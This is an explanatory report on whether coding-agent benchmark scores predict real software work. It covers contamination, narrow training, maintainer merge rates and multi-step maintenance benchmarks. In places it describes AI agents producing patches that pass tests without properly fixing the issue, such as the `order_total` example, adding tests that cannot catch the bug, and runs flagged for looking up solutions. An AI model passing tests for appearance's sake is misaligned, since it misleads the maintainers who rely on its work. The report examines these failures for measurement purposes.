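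The control is small, however. GPT-5.4-mini solved only 19 of the 110 tasks. On Verified, the disguise reduced its successes by about a quarter. The same proportional drop here would be four or five tasks, which random variation could mask. The newer tasks were also much harder for this model, so the few it solved may have been ones where the bug was easy to find whatever the names were. Chen and colleagues didn't run the control on the other models.

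Even a larger control would not show whether a model has memorized the fix or is just familiar with Django's code. When Chen and colleagues disguised three other projects and asked questions about their code, GPT-5.4-mini's average score fell from 70.4 to 65.7, while DeepSeek V4 Flash's barely changed. These tasks didn't involve fixing anything, however.

The distinction matters for a forecast because knowledge of Django would also help a model fix a new Django bug. A Django maintainer therefore has little reason to discount a score that reflects this knowledge, but a company with private code should, since no outside model will know the code's layout. Even for that company, the scores on disguised code may be too pessimistic, because the names in its code presumably describe what the code does.

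### Training for one type of task

Developers can train models on many tasks like those in SWE-bench. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* lists SWE-smith, a collection of 50,000 artificial tasks, and the 2025 paper that introduced *SWE-rebench* released more than 21,000 tasks from real repositories for training agents. Developers can train a model on these without using any of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

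Shibaev and colleagues, most of them at JetBrains, which makes programming tools, tested whether this practice helps with other work. In August 2026 they reported results for seven open models that various groups had trained on records of agents resolving issues. They compared each model with the one it was built from, using the three Django tasks described earlier (writing a method, finishing a half-written one and repairing a broken one) and self-contained contest problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark.

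Seven models and four tests give 28 comparisons. The extra training lowered the score in 18 of them and raised it in 10. For one of the seven, SWE-agent-LM-32B, which is built on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the results were:

| Test | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 7.0% | 40.2% | +33.2 |
| Writing a Django method | 64.1% | 66.6% | +2.5 |
| Finishing a Django method | 60.2% | 55.2% | −5.0 |
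| Repairing a Django method | 47.4% | 40.1% | −7.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 28.2% | 25.2% | −2.9 |

The SWE-bench score is nearly six times as high, while the other scores changed little or fell. Each model attempted each task only once, so the smaller changes may be due to chance. On the 359 Django methods, a gain of 2.5 points means nine more methods written correctly.

The ten gains were uneven across tasks. Six of the seven models got better at writing a method from its description, but only one got better at finishing methods and only one at repairing them. The decline in repair is surprising, since most SWE-bench tasks are bug fixes.

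Part of the decline comes from the format of the answers. SWE-agent-LM-7B fell from 52.9% to 5.9% on writing methods, largely because it wrapped its code in tags that the marking program couldn't read. Across the three Django tests, format problems caused 47% of the new failures and mistakes in the code caused 53%. Without SWE-agent-LM-7B, there are 14 declines and 10 gains, which is closer to no overall effect than to a general decline.

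The lack of a harness is a more serious limitation, because the seven models had learned to work as agents. Shibaev and colleagues ran one comparison with a harness, giving the models ten steps to write a Django method. SWE-agent-LM-32B passed 39.6% of the tasks, compared with 8.6% for the model it was built from. The SWE-bench training therefore did carry over to a different task when the model worked as an agent. With 75 steps, SWE-agent-LM-32B reached 63.5%, slightly below its 66.6% without a harness. The researchers didn't give the original model 75 steps, so it isn't clear how much of the gap would have remained.

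Shibaev and colleagues also trained two models on each of the three Django tasks. Every model improved on the task it was trained on, but 13 of the 18 scores on other tests fell. Training the larger model to complete methods raised its score on that task by 14.5 points but lowered its repair score by 22.8 points.

All the models in these comparisons are small and had extra training on a narrow set of tasks. Leading companies train much larger models on a far wider mix. The study shows that a SWE-bench score can rise by 13 to 33 points without similar gains elsewhere, but not that this has happened to Claude, GPT or Gemini.

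### Why large gaps between models tend to carry over

But the same study also contains evidence that a much better SWE-bench model is usually better at other programming too. Shibaev and colleagues ran eight commercial models on the Django tests. All eight beat Qwen2.5-Coder-32B at writing and repairing methods, and six beat it at finishing them. Claude Opus 4.5 led it by 24 points on writing, 16 on finishing and 31 on repair.

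Analyses of many benchmarks also find that models that score well on one tend to score well on others. Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means that the models rank in the same order on both and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding benchmarks, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found positive correlations between all 28 pairs of eight benchmarks.

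Correlations like these depend heavily on which models are compared. Suppose nine models come from three generations of three, and every model beats all those from earlier generations on two benchmarks, but the benchmarks rank the models within each generation in opposite order. The rank correlation across all nine is still 0.80. Epoch AI warns about this effect because some of its benchmarks cover models released years apart. A high correlation is therefore good evidence that a new model will beat one from two years ago at most things, but it is little help in choosing between two current models.

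Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to look for common factors behind benchmark scores. The weighted sum of scores that explains the most variation between models accounts for about half of that variation. SWE-bench Verified has a weight of 0.23 in this sum, not far below the 0.30 of GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

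The data includes some repository work, from SWE-bench Verified and from GSO-Bench, which tests whether a model can make code in existing projects run faster. But both use automatic scoring, and none of the 12 benchmarks with the largest weights records whether a maintainer accepted a change. The analysis shows how well benchmarks predict each other, which is weaker evidence about real commits.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the common factor. Models may have a single underlying ability that improves everything at once, or many separate abilities that all improve because developers work on each one. In the second case, a high SWE-bench score would predict skill at merging edits, for example, only if developers had also trained the model for merging.

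Epoch AI sees some evidence for separate abilities in a second, weaker factor, though this factor is only borderline significant. Models that score high on it do well on agent tasks but relatively badly on vision and advanced mathematics. The top five are all Claude models, which Epoch AI thinks reflects Anthropic's focus on agents.

When models are close together, their ranking can depend on the test. Qwen3-32B beats Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on SWE-bench Verified (23.0% to 7.0%) but trails it at completing Django methods (43.5% to 60.2%). Among leading models, GPT-5 is slightly behind Gemini 3 Pro at writing Django methods (84.7% to 86.4%) but far ahead at repairing them (79.7% to 61.0%).

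Rankings that combine several benchmarks can also change when one benchmark is replaced. In June 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the switch raised OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 from 65 points to 76, moving it past Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73.

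A harder set of tasks from the same source can have a similar effect. On the 642 tasks of SWE-bench Pro V2, a repaired version of the benchmark, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 94.9% and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 93.2%. On a subset of 51 hard tasks, Dan and colleagues report that Gemini scored 58.8% and Claude scored 88.2%. The two models were run in different harnesses, which may explain part of the difference.

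### Benchmarks with newer tasks

One response to contamination is to keep adding tasks that are too new to be in a model's training data. SWE-bench-Live started in May 2025 with 1,319 tasks from 93 Python repositories, all based on issues created since January 2024. A month later it had 1,565 tasks from 164 repositories. SWE-bench-Live adds tasks quickly by using an agent to install each project and get its tests running, which people had to do by hand for the original SWE-bench. The project has since added separate sets for other languages and for Windows.

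The best combination in the first trials, the OpenHands harness with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, resolved 19.25% of the new tasks, compared with 43.20% on SWE-bench. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* suggests that models may be overfitting to the older benchmark. That may explain part of the 24-point gap, but the new tasks also come from many more projects, and nobody reviewed them for vague descriptions or unfair tests. The results therefore don't show how much of the gap comes from contamination and how much from differences in difficulty and task quality.

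SWE-rebench also deals with differences between harnesses. *SWE-rebench* explains that its team runs every model itself, with the same simple harness, the same instructions and usually the same limit on how much text the model can process at once. On the SWE-rebench website, the team also argues for averaging several runs, because reporting only the best one would exaggerate an agent's ability. These practices make comparisons between models fairer, although a developer who uses a different harness may get different results.

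Using only new tasks leaves fewer of them for each comparison. The February 2026 update had 57 tasks, and the top six models scored between 60.9% and 65.3%, according to AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench*. At that size, the standard error on a score of 65% is about 6 points, more than the gap between first and sixth place. By June the whole collection had 860 tasks, according to *SWE-rebench leaderboard* (Andriushchenko, 2026). A score on all 860 would have a standard error of only 1.6 points, but many of those tasks would be old enough to be in the newest models' training data. The February tasks will likewise not stay new for models trained later.

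New tasks also don't remove the advantage of training for a particular format. SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench use the same type of task as SWE-bench, so a model trained heavily on resolving issues keeps its advantage on both. SWE-bench-Live selects tasks by similar rules to SWE-bench, so it leaves out the same kinds of work. Its tests can also have the same faults as older tests, and they need checking again each time new tasks are added.

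## Whether maintainers would merge patches that pass

Tests check what a program does when it runs. A maintainer also reads the change and decides whether the project should keep it. Suppose an agent submits this version of the shop's `order_total`:

```python
def order_total(order):
    for line in list(order.lines):
        if line.cancelled:
            order.lines.remove(line)
    total = Money(0, "USD")
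    for line in order.lines:
        total = total + line.unit_price * line.quantity
    return total
```

This patch passes the developer's test, which checks one order with one cancelled line, by deleting the cancelled line from the order. A page that lists a customer's cancelled items would therefore be empty once anyone had looked at the total. The patch also starts the total at zero US dollars, so it would fail on an order in euros if `Money` refuses to add two currencies. A maintainer could spot both problems by reading the code.

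### What a review covers

Better tests could catch a harmful side effect like the deleted line, but much of a review concerns code that already works. The maintainer may object if the agent also reformatted the rest of the file, because the extra edits hide the real change. If the project already has a function that lists an order's active lines, the maintainer will usually want the patch to call it, since someone can later change one copy of a duplicated rule and miss the other. Unclear names and needlessly long code also make later work harder.

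Reviewers also look at the tests that come with a patch. Suppose the agent fixes a bug that affects orders with cancelled lines, but adds a test that uses an order without any. That test passes on both the old and new code, so it wouldn't fail if the bug came back.

In August 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempts at 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects (*METR Research Update*, 2025). The code often worked, but nobody could easily have used it as it was, because of poor test coverage, formatting or general quality. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of the study warned against taking the absolute numbers too seriously. The reader also asked for a repeat with a newer model, saying that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was notorious for ignoring what users wanted.

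### METR's study with four maintainers

In March 2026, Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu, Joel Becker and Nate Rush of METR reported a larger study in which maintainers were the reviewers. They recruited two maintainers from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (which builds documentation) and one from pytest. The three projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

METR took patches for those tasks from Epoch AI's benchmark runs of five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. It posted each patch as a pull request on a private copy of the repository in its historical state. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches, 265 of which had passed the tests. They also reviewed 47 randomly chosen human patches that the projects had merged at the time.

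For each patch, the maintainer either accepted it or requested changes and gave the main reason. METR told the maintainers that some patches came from people, but not which ones. They may sometimes have guessed, because AI code can have a recognisable style and the human patches were already part of the project. They reviewed several patches for the same issue over time, but METR found no sign that this made them harsher or more lenient.

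The maintainers reviewed the patches without the projects' usual automated checks, which couldn't run on the old code. Instead, METR told them that the patches had passed a set of tests. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, because nobody had asked the agents to write any, and removed leftover debugging files from the agents' patches. Both choices favoured the agents.

The main analysis counts every patch that failed the benchmark's tests as a patch maintainers would reject. To check this, METR had maintainers review 31 failing patches for 27 issues, and they found a valid patch for only one issue. METR didn't choose these patches at random, and with so few issues, the true share of issues with a valid failing patch could be close to 20%. The result is therefore consistent with OpenAI's finding that at least 16.4% of Verified tasks have serious flaws.

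### Adjusting for rejected human patches

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although the projects had merged all of them. Reviewers evidently disagree with each other, or projects change their standards over time. METR therefore divides each model's merge rate by the human one:

adjusted merge rate = share of tasks with an accepted patch / 0.68

A model whose patches are accepted for 34% of tasks gets an adjusted rate of 50%. The test scores need no adjustment because all the human patches pass the tests.

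On average, the merge rate was 34.9 percentage points below the test score before the adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterwards (standard error 2.7). The adjustment divides the merge rate by 0.68, which raised it by 34.9 − 24.2 = 10.7 points. If M is the average unadjusted merge rate, then M/0.68 − M = 10.7, so M is about 23%.

| Average for the five models | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| Patch passes the tests | 58% |
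| Maintainer accepts the patch, unadjusted | 23% |
| Maintainer accepts the patch, adjusted | 33% |

The maintainers accepted about 39% of the AI patches that passed, compared with 68% of the human ones. Dividing the AI rate by the human rate gives about 58%, so maintainers would still reject about 42% of passing patches after the adjustment. METR describes this as roughly half. The trade publication LeadDev reported that maintainers would reject between half and two-thirds, which matches the unadjusted results. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, about half would never get into the project. That goes further than the study, in which maintainers requested changes but never saw a revised version.

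The adjustment corrects for good patches that maintainers reject because their reviewing is inconsistent, but they may also accept some bad ones. If they accept 10% of the patches they ought to reject, the formula used for test errors gives 39% = 0.68r + 0.10(1 − r), where r is the share of passing patches that really are good enough. That makes r 50% instead of 58%.

The 68% is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 30 points, still large even at the low end. METR's standard error of 2.7 does not include this uncertainty.

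Maintainers also rated how close each patch was to being mergeable. The human patches averaged 90%, so many of the rejected ones probably needed only small changes. METR repeated the analysis, counting any passing patch rated above 80% as a success. Under this easier standard, the unadjusted gap was still 23.8 points, so the AI patches' problems weren't all minor.

### Why the maintainers requested changes

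METR sorted the reasons for rejection into three main groups. A patch might not fix the issue properly, might break other code, or might work but fall short on quality, for example by being too long or ignoring the project's conventions. Stronger tests can also catch patches that don't fix the issue, so adding the losses in this study to those in the studies of stronger tests would count some patches twice.

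Maintainers' reasons for rejecting passing patches changed as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that didn't do what they were supposed to. With Claude Opus 4, more patches failed only on code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in that area. METR judged GPT-5 to be much weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

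METR also estimated each model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need to complete tasks that the model succeeds at 50% of the time.

| Model | Passing patches reviewed | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
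| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second when patches are scored by tests, but ties for last with a much older model when maintainers decide whether to merge them. A buyer who chose between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 by test score could therefore have picked the model whose patches needed more rework.

However, the exact times are unreliable. The easiest tasks in Verified are labeled only "under 15 minutes", so a horizon of 2 or 8 minutes is an extrapolation. METR also doesn't mention adjusting these figures for the 68% baseline, which makes a 50% success rate harder to reach. METR considers only the large difference between the two columns well supported.

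### Whether merge rates are rising more slowly

METR estimates that, from one model to the next, test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than merge rates, with a standard error of 5.5. If that is right, benchmark progress overstates how quickly agents are getting better at work that maintainers accept. But the difference isn't statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and it depends heavily on which results METR includes.

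| Results included | Gap between test score and merge rate | How much more slowly merge rates rose, in points a year (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| All, adjusted | 24.2 points | 9.6 (5.5) |
| All, unadjusted | 34.9 points | 15.5 (4.6) |
| Without GPT-5, adjusted | 20.6 points | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn only, adjusted | 18.3 points | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx only, adjusted | 23.3 points | 21.4 (7.6) |
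| pytest only, adjusted | 43.1 points | 23.7 (10.5) |

The gap between test scores and merge rates appears in every row, but merge rates didn't always rise more slowly than test scores. In scikit-learn, they rose faster. When METR left out GPT-5 in one version of the analysis, because it wasn't the best model on the benchmark at release, more than half of the difference in trend disappeared. With only five models, one unusual result can change the trend substantially.

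The gap for pytest is more than twice the gap for scikit-learn, but one maintainer reviewed all the pytest patches, so the study can't separate the project's standards from that maintainer's own strictness.

According to AI Paper Delta's *Are LLM merge rates not getting better?*, a reanalysis from the same month examined whether merge rates had risen at all. That summary wrongly describes METR's human patches as a mixture of merged and unmerged ones, so it is a poor guide to the reanalysis's findings. The question is still reasonable, because the five models' time horizons based on maintainers' decisions do not rise steadily. In order of release, they are 2, 6, 4, 2 and 8 minutes.

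### What the study says about other models and projects

METR argues against reading a score of 60% on SWE-bench Verified as meaning that a model can resolve 60% of real issues. It doesn't claim that agents can't write patches that maintainers would accept, and it thinks better prompting could solve many of the quality problems. It also doesn't claim that it compared AI and human developers on equal terms, or that benchmarks are useless for comparing models.

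The study probably differs most from ordinary work in that agents couldn't revise their patches. Pull requests often develop through long exchanges between maintainers and contributors, according to OpenAI. The human patches in the study were final versions, written after any such exchange, while the agents' patches were first attempts. An agent told to use an existing function might well have done so in its next version. The study therefore doesn't measure how many of the agents' patches maintainers would eventually merge, though each extra round of revision would take some of the maintainers' time.

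The effect of the missing automated checks is harder to judge. Normally an agent could correct its formatting after a failed style check, before a maintainer saw the patch. But a full test run might also have exposed breakages that the maintainers missed. Maintainers in 2026 may also judge patches for old issues by newer standards. That should affect human and AI patches alike, so the adjustment probably removes some of the effect. However, maintainers may have accepted more of the human patches if they recognised them as ones their project had already merged.

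Test scores on METR's sample are close to those on all of SWE-bench Verified, so the tasks don't seem unusually hard. But the sample has no tasks from Django, the benchmark's largest source, and all the patches came from one harness.

The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025. Scores on Verified have since reached 97%, and the study doesn't provide a reliable way to convert such a score into a merge rate. Subtracting the average gap of 24 points gives 73%, while assuming that 58% of passing patches are good enough to merge gives 56%. Newer models may also write cleaner code, which would make both figures too low.

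### How FrontierCode grades a patch

Having maintainers review every patch is slow and expensive, so for FrontierCode, launched in June 2026, Cognition had maintainers write down their standards in advance. Cognition also sells a coding agent, Devin. More than 20 developers wrote 150 tasks based on 36 open-source repositories they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. The task descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro. The agent being tested also gets the project's rules on testing, formatting and style, but must work out the rest from the code.

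Each task has a rubric, a list of criteria with weights. A mixture of programs and language models checks them.

| What the rubric covers | How Cognition checks it |
|---|---|
| Solving the problem | Hidden tests. For open-ended tasks, a language model first adapts the tests or the code so that different names or wording don't cause a failure. |
| Avoiding regressions and following build and style rules | Commands run in the repository have to finish without an error. |
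| Quality of the agent's own tests | The tests have to fail on the old code. |
| Scope | The patch has to stay within limits on which files and how many lines it changes. A language model sometimes checks that the edits stay in the right part of a file. |
| Code quality | A language model compares the patch with a written description of what the maintainer wants. |

The check on the agent's tests would catch the useless `order_total` test, because that test passes on the old code. The scope check would catch a patch that reformatted half the project.

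The maintainer decides which criteria a patch must meet to be merged. Cognition calls these blockers, and a patch that fails any of them scores zero. A patch that meets every blocker scores the weighted share of all the criteria it meets. For example, a patch that meets criteria worth 85 of 100 points scores 85% if the other 15 points are for non-blocking readability criteria, but 0% if they include a blocker.

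Cognition also reports a pass rate, the share of patches that meet every blocker. In a June post on X, Cognition (2026) reported that Claude Sonnet 5 had a pass rate of 57.6% and a score of 53.8% on the full set of tasks. Its passing patches therefore earned about 93% of the available points on average. Failed blockers accounted for 42.4 of the 46.2 points the model lost, so the score depends mostly on which criteria the maintainers chose as blockers.

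Each task author also tested their own rubrics by writing a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution to see whether it would pass, and a correct but unusual one to see whether it would fail. Cognition says the resulting false-positive rate is 81% lower than SWE-bench Pro's. Elsewhere in the same announcement, it describes the 81% reduction as covering all grading errors, compared with other leading benchmarks, so it isn't clear exactly what the number measures.

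### FrontierCode scores by subset and version

The original version has three sets of tasks, each contained in the next. Diamond has the 50 hardest tasks, Main has the 100 hardest and Extended has all 150. Cognition runs each model five times at every reasoning setting and reports the average for the best setting. The launch results for the leading model and the best open one were:

| Set | Claude Opus 4.8 | Kimi K2.6 |
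|---|---|---|
| Diamond (50 tasks) | 13.4% | 3.8% |
| Main (100 tasks) | 34.3% | 16% |
| Extended (150 tasks) | 51.8% | 37% |

Because the sets overlap, these scores also show roughly how the models did on the easier tasks. If each model's best setting was the same for every set, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged about 87% on the 50 tasks outside Main, and Kimi K2.6 about 79%. The 13.4% on Diamond therefore reflects how Cognition chose the tasks as much as it reflects the model's ability. If Cognition picked the hardest tasks by looking at which ones models failed, that selection partly caused the low scores on Diamond.

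Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a revised version that reports results only for Main and Extended. This version lets agents use the internet but gives zero to any run that Cognition flags for looking up the solution. Version 2.0 followed in October 2026 with more repositories. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) says the reference solutions change 89% more lines on average than those in version 1.1, and the tasks include 43% more blockers. The announcement gives results on both versions for eight models.

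| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 Main | FrontierCode 2.0 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 points |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 points |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 points |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 points |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 points |
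| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 points |

Anthropic has since reported 49.1% on version 2.0 for Claude Fable 5.2. The best score on Main rose from 34.3% at launch to 54.6% on version 1.1, but the changes to the benchmark may account for some of that rise.

Cognition presents both versions as measures of whether a patch is good enough to merge, but SWE-2 trails the leader by 4.6 points on version 1.1 and by 21.6 points on version 2.0. One reason may be that version 2.0 emphasizes thoroughness, which covers unstated requirements that an agent should infer. For example, an agent might have to notice that a reported bug also exists in a second part of the code, as in the Django username fix.

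### Merge decisions and personal taste

One of Cognition's own examples shows how hard it is to separate a good standard from a preference. The task, from a C++ project called jsonschema, is to add a `LOG_WARNING` function and use it for every warning the program prints. The function adds the word "warning:" and sends the text to standard error. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used `LOG_WARNING` for the first line and wrote the rest directly to standard error. The program prints exactly what it should, but the patch scores zero because the maintainer required the whole message to go through `LOG_WARNING`.

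The maintainer has a practical reason for not merging the patch. If somebody later changes `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, the first line of each long warning will go to the file and the rest will still appear on the screen. Even so, another maintainer might have merged the patch and fixed this later, or asked in a comment for a fix, which the agent could have made in a minute.

In a Hacker News thread posted by streamer45, a member of the FrontierCode team said the tasks were meant to capture maintainers' "opinion & taste". The Context's *FrontierCode* (2026) argues that the rubrics make subjective judgements more consistent and easier to trace, but don't make them objective. A group of maintainers and Cognition researchers now decides what counts as good code, whereas a single reviewer might have before.

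A patch for jsonschema has to satisfy the people who run jsonschema, so a forecast for that project should account for their taste. A company with its own habits has less reason to expect the same results. Neither FrontierCode's launch announcement nor METR's study reports how often two maintainers of one project agree about the same patch. METR had two reviewers for scikit-learn but divided the patches between them.

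The rubrics may also be stricter than real merge decisions. The reference solution differs from the pull request that the project merged in 60% of tasks in the original FrontierCode and 80% in version 2.0. Cognition says its checks often found subtle problems in the merged code, including a security flaw that it reported to the project. So some of the human changes that maintainers merged might fail the benchmark.

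Scoring the original pull requests with the rubrics would give a human baseline like METR's 68%, but the launch announcement doesn't include one. Claude Opus 5.5's 45.5% would be about three-quarters of the human level if those pull requests averaged 60%, but less than half if they averaged 95%.

Cognition also has a commercial interest in the results, because it ranks its own models on its own benchmark. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertised SWE-2's score of 50.0% on version 1.1 Main as within one point of Claude Fable 5.1's, at a 64% lower cost. A month later, version 2.0 moved SWE-2 from third to sixth among the eight models, which would be unexpected if the benchmark were designed to favor it.

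There is also little sign that Cognition trained SWE-2 specifically for version 1.1. SWE-2 beats Kimi K3, the model it was built from, by 5.8 points on version 1.1 and by 6.2 points on version 2.0. But Cognition said at launch that it had no plans to release the tasks, to avoid contamination, so outsiders can't check whether the rubrics favour a particular style of code.

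## Single changes compared with long sequences of changes

SWE-bench and most other repository benchmarks discard an agent's patch once the tests have run, and the next task starts from code that people wrote, so the agent never has to work with its own earlier changes. In a real project, the version of `order_total` that deletes cancelled lines would stay in the shop's code. If the next request were for a page of refunds on cancelled items, the page would be empty for some orders, and somebody would have to trace the fault to the old change.

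Even a small risk per change adds up over a long history. If an agent has a 95% chance of avoiding harm with each change, and the changes are independent, its chance of getting through 71 of them without harm is

0.95⁷¹ ≈ 0.026,

or 2.6%. At 98% per change, the figure would be about 24%. A difference of three points on single changes can therefore matter a great deal over a long sequence.

### Why real changes aren't independent

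In a long sequence of changes, a mistake can make later requests harder, but a later change can also repair it. Projects also vary in difficulty, so some may cause repeated problems and others none.

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) measured these effects with 280 chains of 20 requests each, taken from the histories of 140 Python projects. The agent gets each request in a new conversation and works on the code it left after the previous request. Hidden tests check the result, but the agent never learns whether it passed.

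The ten models completed about 95% of requests given one at a time. If requests in a chain of 20 were independent, the models would complete 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of chains without a failure. They actually completed 39%. The estimate is close because this measure depends only on whether any request fails. The same calculation underestimates how often the final code passes every test, because agents sometimes repaired earlier mistakes. On average, 51% of chains ended with every test passing.

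Whether a model completes a request is strongly related to how many earlier requests failed. The table shows how often three of the models completed the next request, by number of earlier failures.

| Earlier requests that failed | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5% | 95.8% | 93.3% |
| One | 93.6% | 92.2% | 88.2% |
| Two | 91.9% | 86.0% | 84.4% |
| Three or more | 78.1% | 61.1% | 81.0% |

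Some of this decline could arise because chains with several failures are harder to begin with. On the first attempt, all ten models failed about 45 of the 280 chains and no model failed about 45 others, while fewer than one chain would be expected in either group by chance. But mistakes also make later work harder. When Cuadron and Gupta gave agents the same requests on the developers' code, failure rates were 9 to 19 points lower than on broken code.

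### SWE-CI and EvoScore

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark meant to measure how well an agent maintains a project over time. CI stands for continuous integration, the practice of merging small changes often and testing the project after each one. The benchmark has 100 tasks from 68 Python repositories. Each task pairs an older version of a project with a later one, on average 233 days and 71 commits apart.

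The agents don't replay those 71 commits, so the 2.6% above is not a forecast for SWE-CI. They get up to 20 rounds to make the older version pass the later version's tests. Two agents, normally running on the same model, share the work:

1. A program runs the later version's tests on the current code and lists those that don't pass.
2. The "architect" agent reads the failing tests and the code, then writes up to five requirements that describe the missing behaviour.
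3. The "programmer" agent edits the code to meet the requirements, and the next round starts from the result.

After each round, SWE-CI calculates a normalized change, which compares the number of passing tests with the numbers at the start and in the later version. If s tests pass at the start, t pass in the later version and n pass now, the normalized change a is

a = (n − s) / (t − s) when n is at least s,

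a = (n − s) / s when n is below s.

A value of 1 means that the agents have closed the whole gap, and −1 means that they have broken every test that passed at the start. EvoScore is a weighted average over the rounds:

EvoScore = (γa₁ + γ²a₂ + γ³a₃ + …) / (γ + γ² + γ³ + …),

where a₁ is the normalized change after the first round, and so on. With γ = 1, every round counts equally. A larger γ gives more weight to later rounds, when the effects of early decisions should show.

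Suppose the shop project passes 100 tests at the start and 120 in the later version, and two agents each work on it for three rounds.

| Round | Agent A: tests passing | Agent A: normalized change | Agent B: tests passing | Agent B: normalized change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 116 | 0.8 | 108 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 112 | 0.6 | 112 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 108 | 0.4 | 116 | 0.8 |

With γ = 1, both agents score 0.6. With γ = 2, the weights are 2, 4 and 8, so agent A scores (1.6 + 2.4 + 3.2)/14 = 0.51 and agent B scores (0.8 + 2.4 + 6.4)/14 = 0.69. B scores higher because it was still making progress at the end, but that could be because it designed the code better or simply because it started slowly.

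EvoScore can also hide regressions, because it uses the total number of passing tests. An agent that fixes 12 tests and breaks 2 gets the same score as one that fixes 10 and breaks none. The penalty for falling below the starting number of passing tests is also small. In the shop project, gaining 10 tests raises the score by 0.5, while losing 10 lowers it by only 0.1.

Chen and colleagues separately report how often an agent finished a task without breaking a passing test (a regression) in any round. Most of the 20 models did this in fewer than a quarter of their runs, and only two, both Claude Opus models, did it in more than half. If every run lasted 20 independent rounds, a model that avoided regressions in 25% of runs would have a 93% chance of avoiding one in each round, and a model that did so in 50% of runs would have a chance of about 97%.

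These shares probably make agents look worse than they would in ordinary use. Both agents were told not to run tests, so the programmer agent couldn't check its own edits, and a broken test counts against a run even if the next round repairs it. The comparison between models is also uneven, because stronger models often finished early and had fewer rounds to break something. Regressions became more frequent in later rounds for 12 of the 20 models, but that is too close to half to establish a trend.

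Chen and colleagues compared the style of the agents' code with that of the developers' code on tasks the agents solved. Fifteen of the 20 models usually did better than the developers on Pylint's checks of things like line length and naming. All 20 did worse on a maintainability index, which takes into account how many different paths run through the code. The agents also changed fewer lines. Chen and colleagues think the developers' extra lines went into better structure. Some probably did, but over 233 days developers also make changes that no test checks, and the agents may have written less partly because they left those changes out.

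### SWE-Milestone

In SWE-Milestone, Deng and colleagues have agents build a series of features in one repository. They wanted tasks larger than a typical commit but smaller than a release, which can combine hundreds of commits. Their system, DeepCommit, uses Claude Opus 4.5 to group commits into milestones:

1. It picks commits that start a new line of development.
2. It adds related commits to each one, based on shared files, dates and linked issues.
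3. It works out which milestones depend on which, mainly by checking whether one commit edits lines that another wrote.
4. It splits milestones that are too large and merges those that are too small.
5. It rebuilds the project in the new order and runs the tests, which exposes any dependencies it missed.

The benchmark has 98 milestones from seven projects in five programming languages. An agent receives each milestone once it has submitted all the prerequisite milestones, and it keeps working on the same code throughout.

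Three measures apply to each milestone. Recall is the share of fail-to-pass tests that the agent fixes. Precision compares the tests it fixes with those it breaks, and the score combines the two:

precision = (fixed + 1) / (fixed + broken + 1),

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

An average milestone has about 17 fail-to-pass tests and 6,200 pass-to-pass tests. An agent that fixes all 17 but breaks 17 of the pass-to-pass tests, under 0.3% of them, has a recall of 100% and a precision of 18/35, or 51%. Its score is 68%, but the milestone doesn't count as resolved.

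Leading models scored over 80% on isolated milestones but at most 38.03% in sequence, which was Claude Opus 4.6's score in the OpenHands harness. For isolated tasks, the agent started each milestone from the developers' code and got the same kind of partial credit as in the sequence. Annotators had also prepared the descriptions by running a strong agent on single milestones and adding missing details. After several rounds, leading models typically scored 80–90%. The isolated score therefore partly reflects how the annotators wrote the tasks and doesn't estimate how well agents handle features in general.

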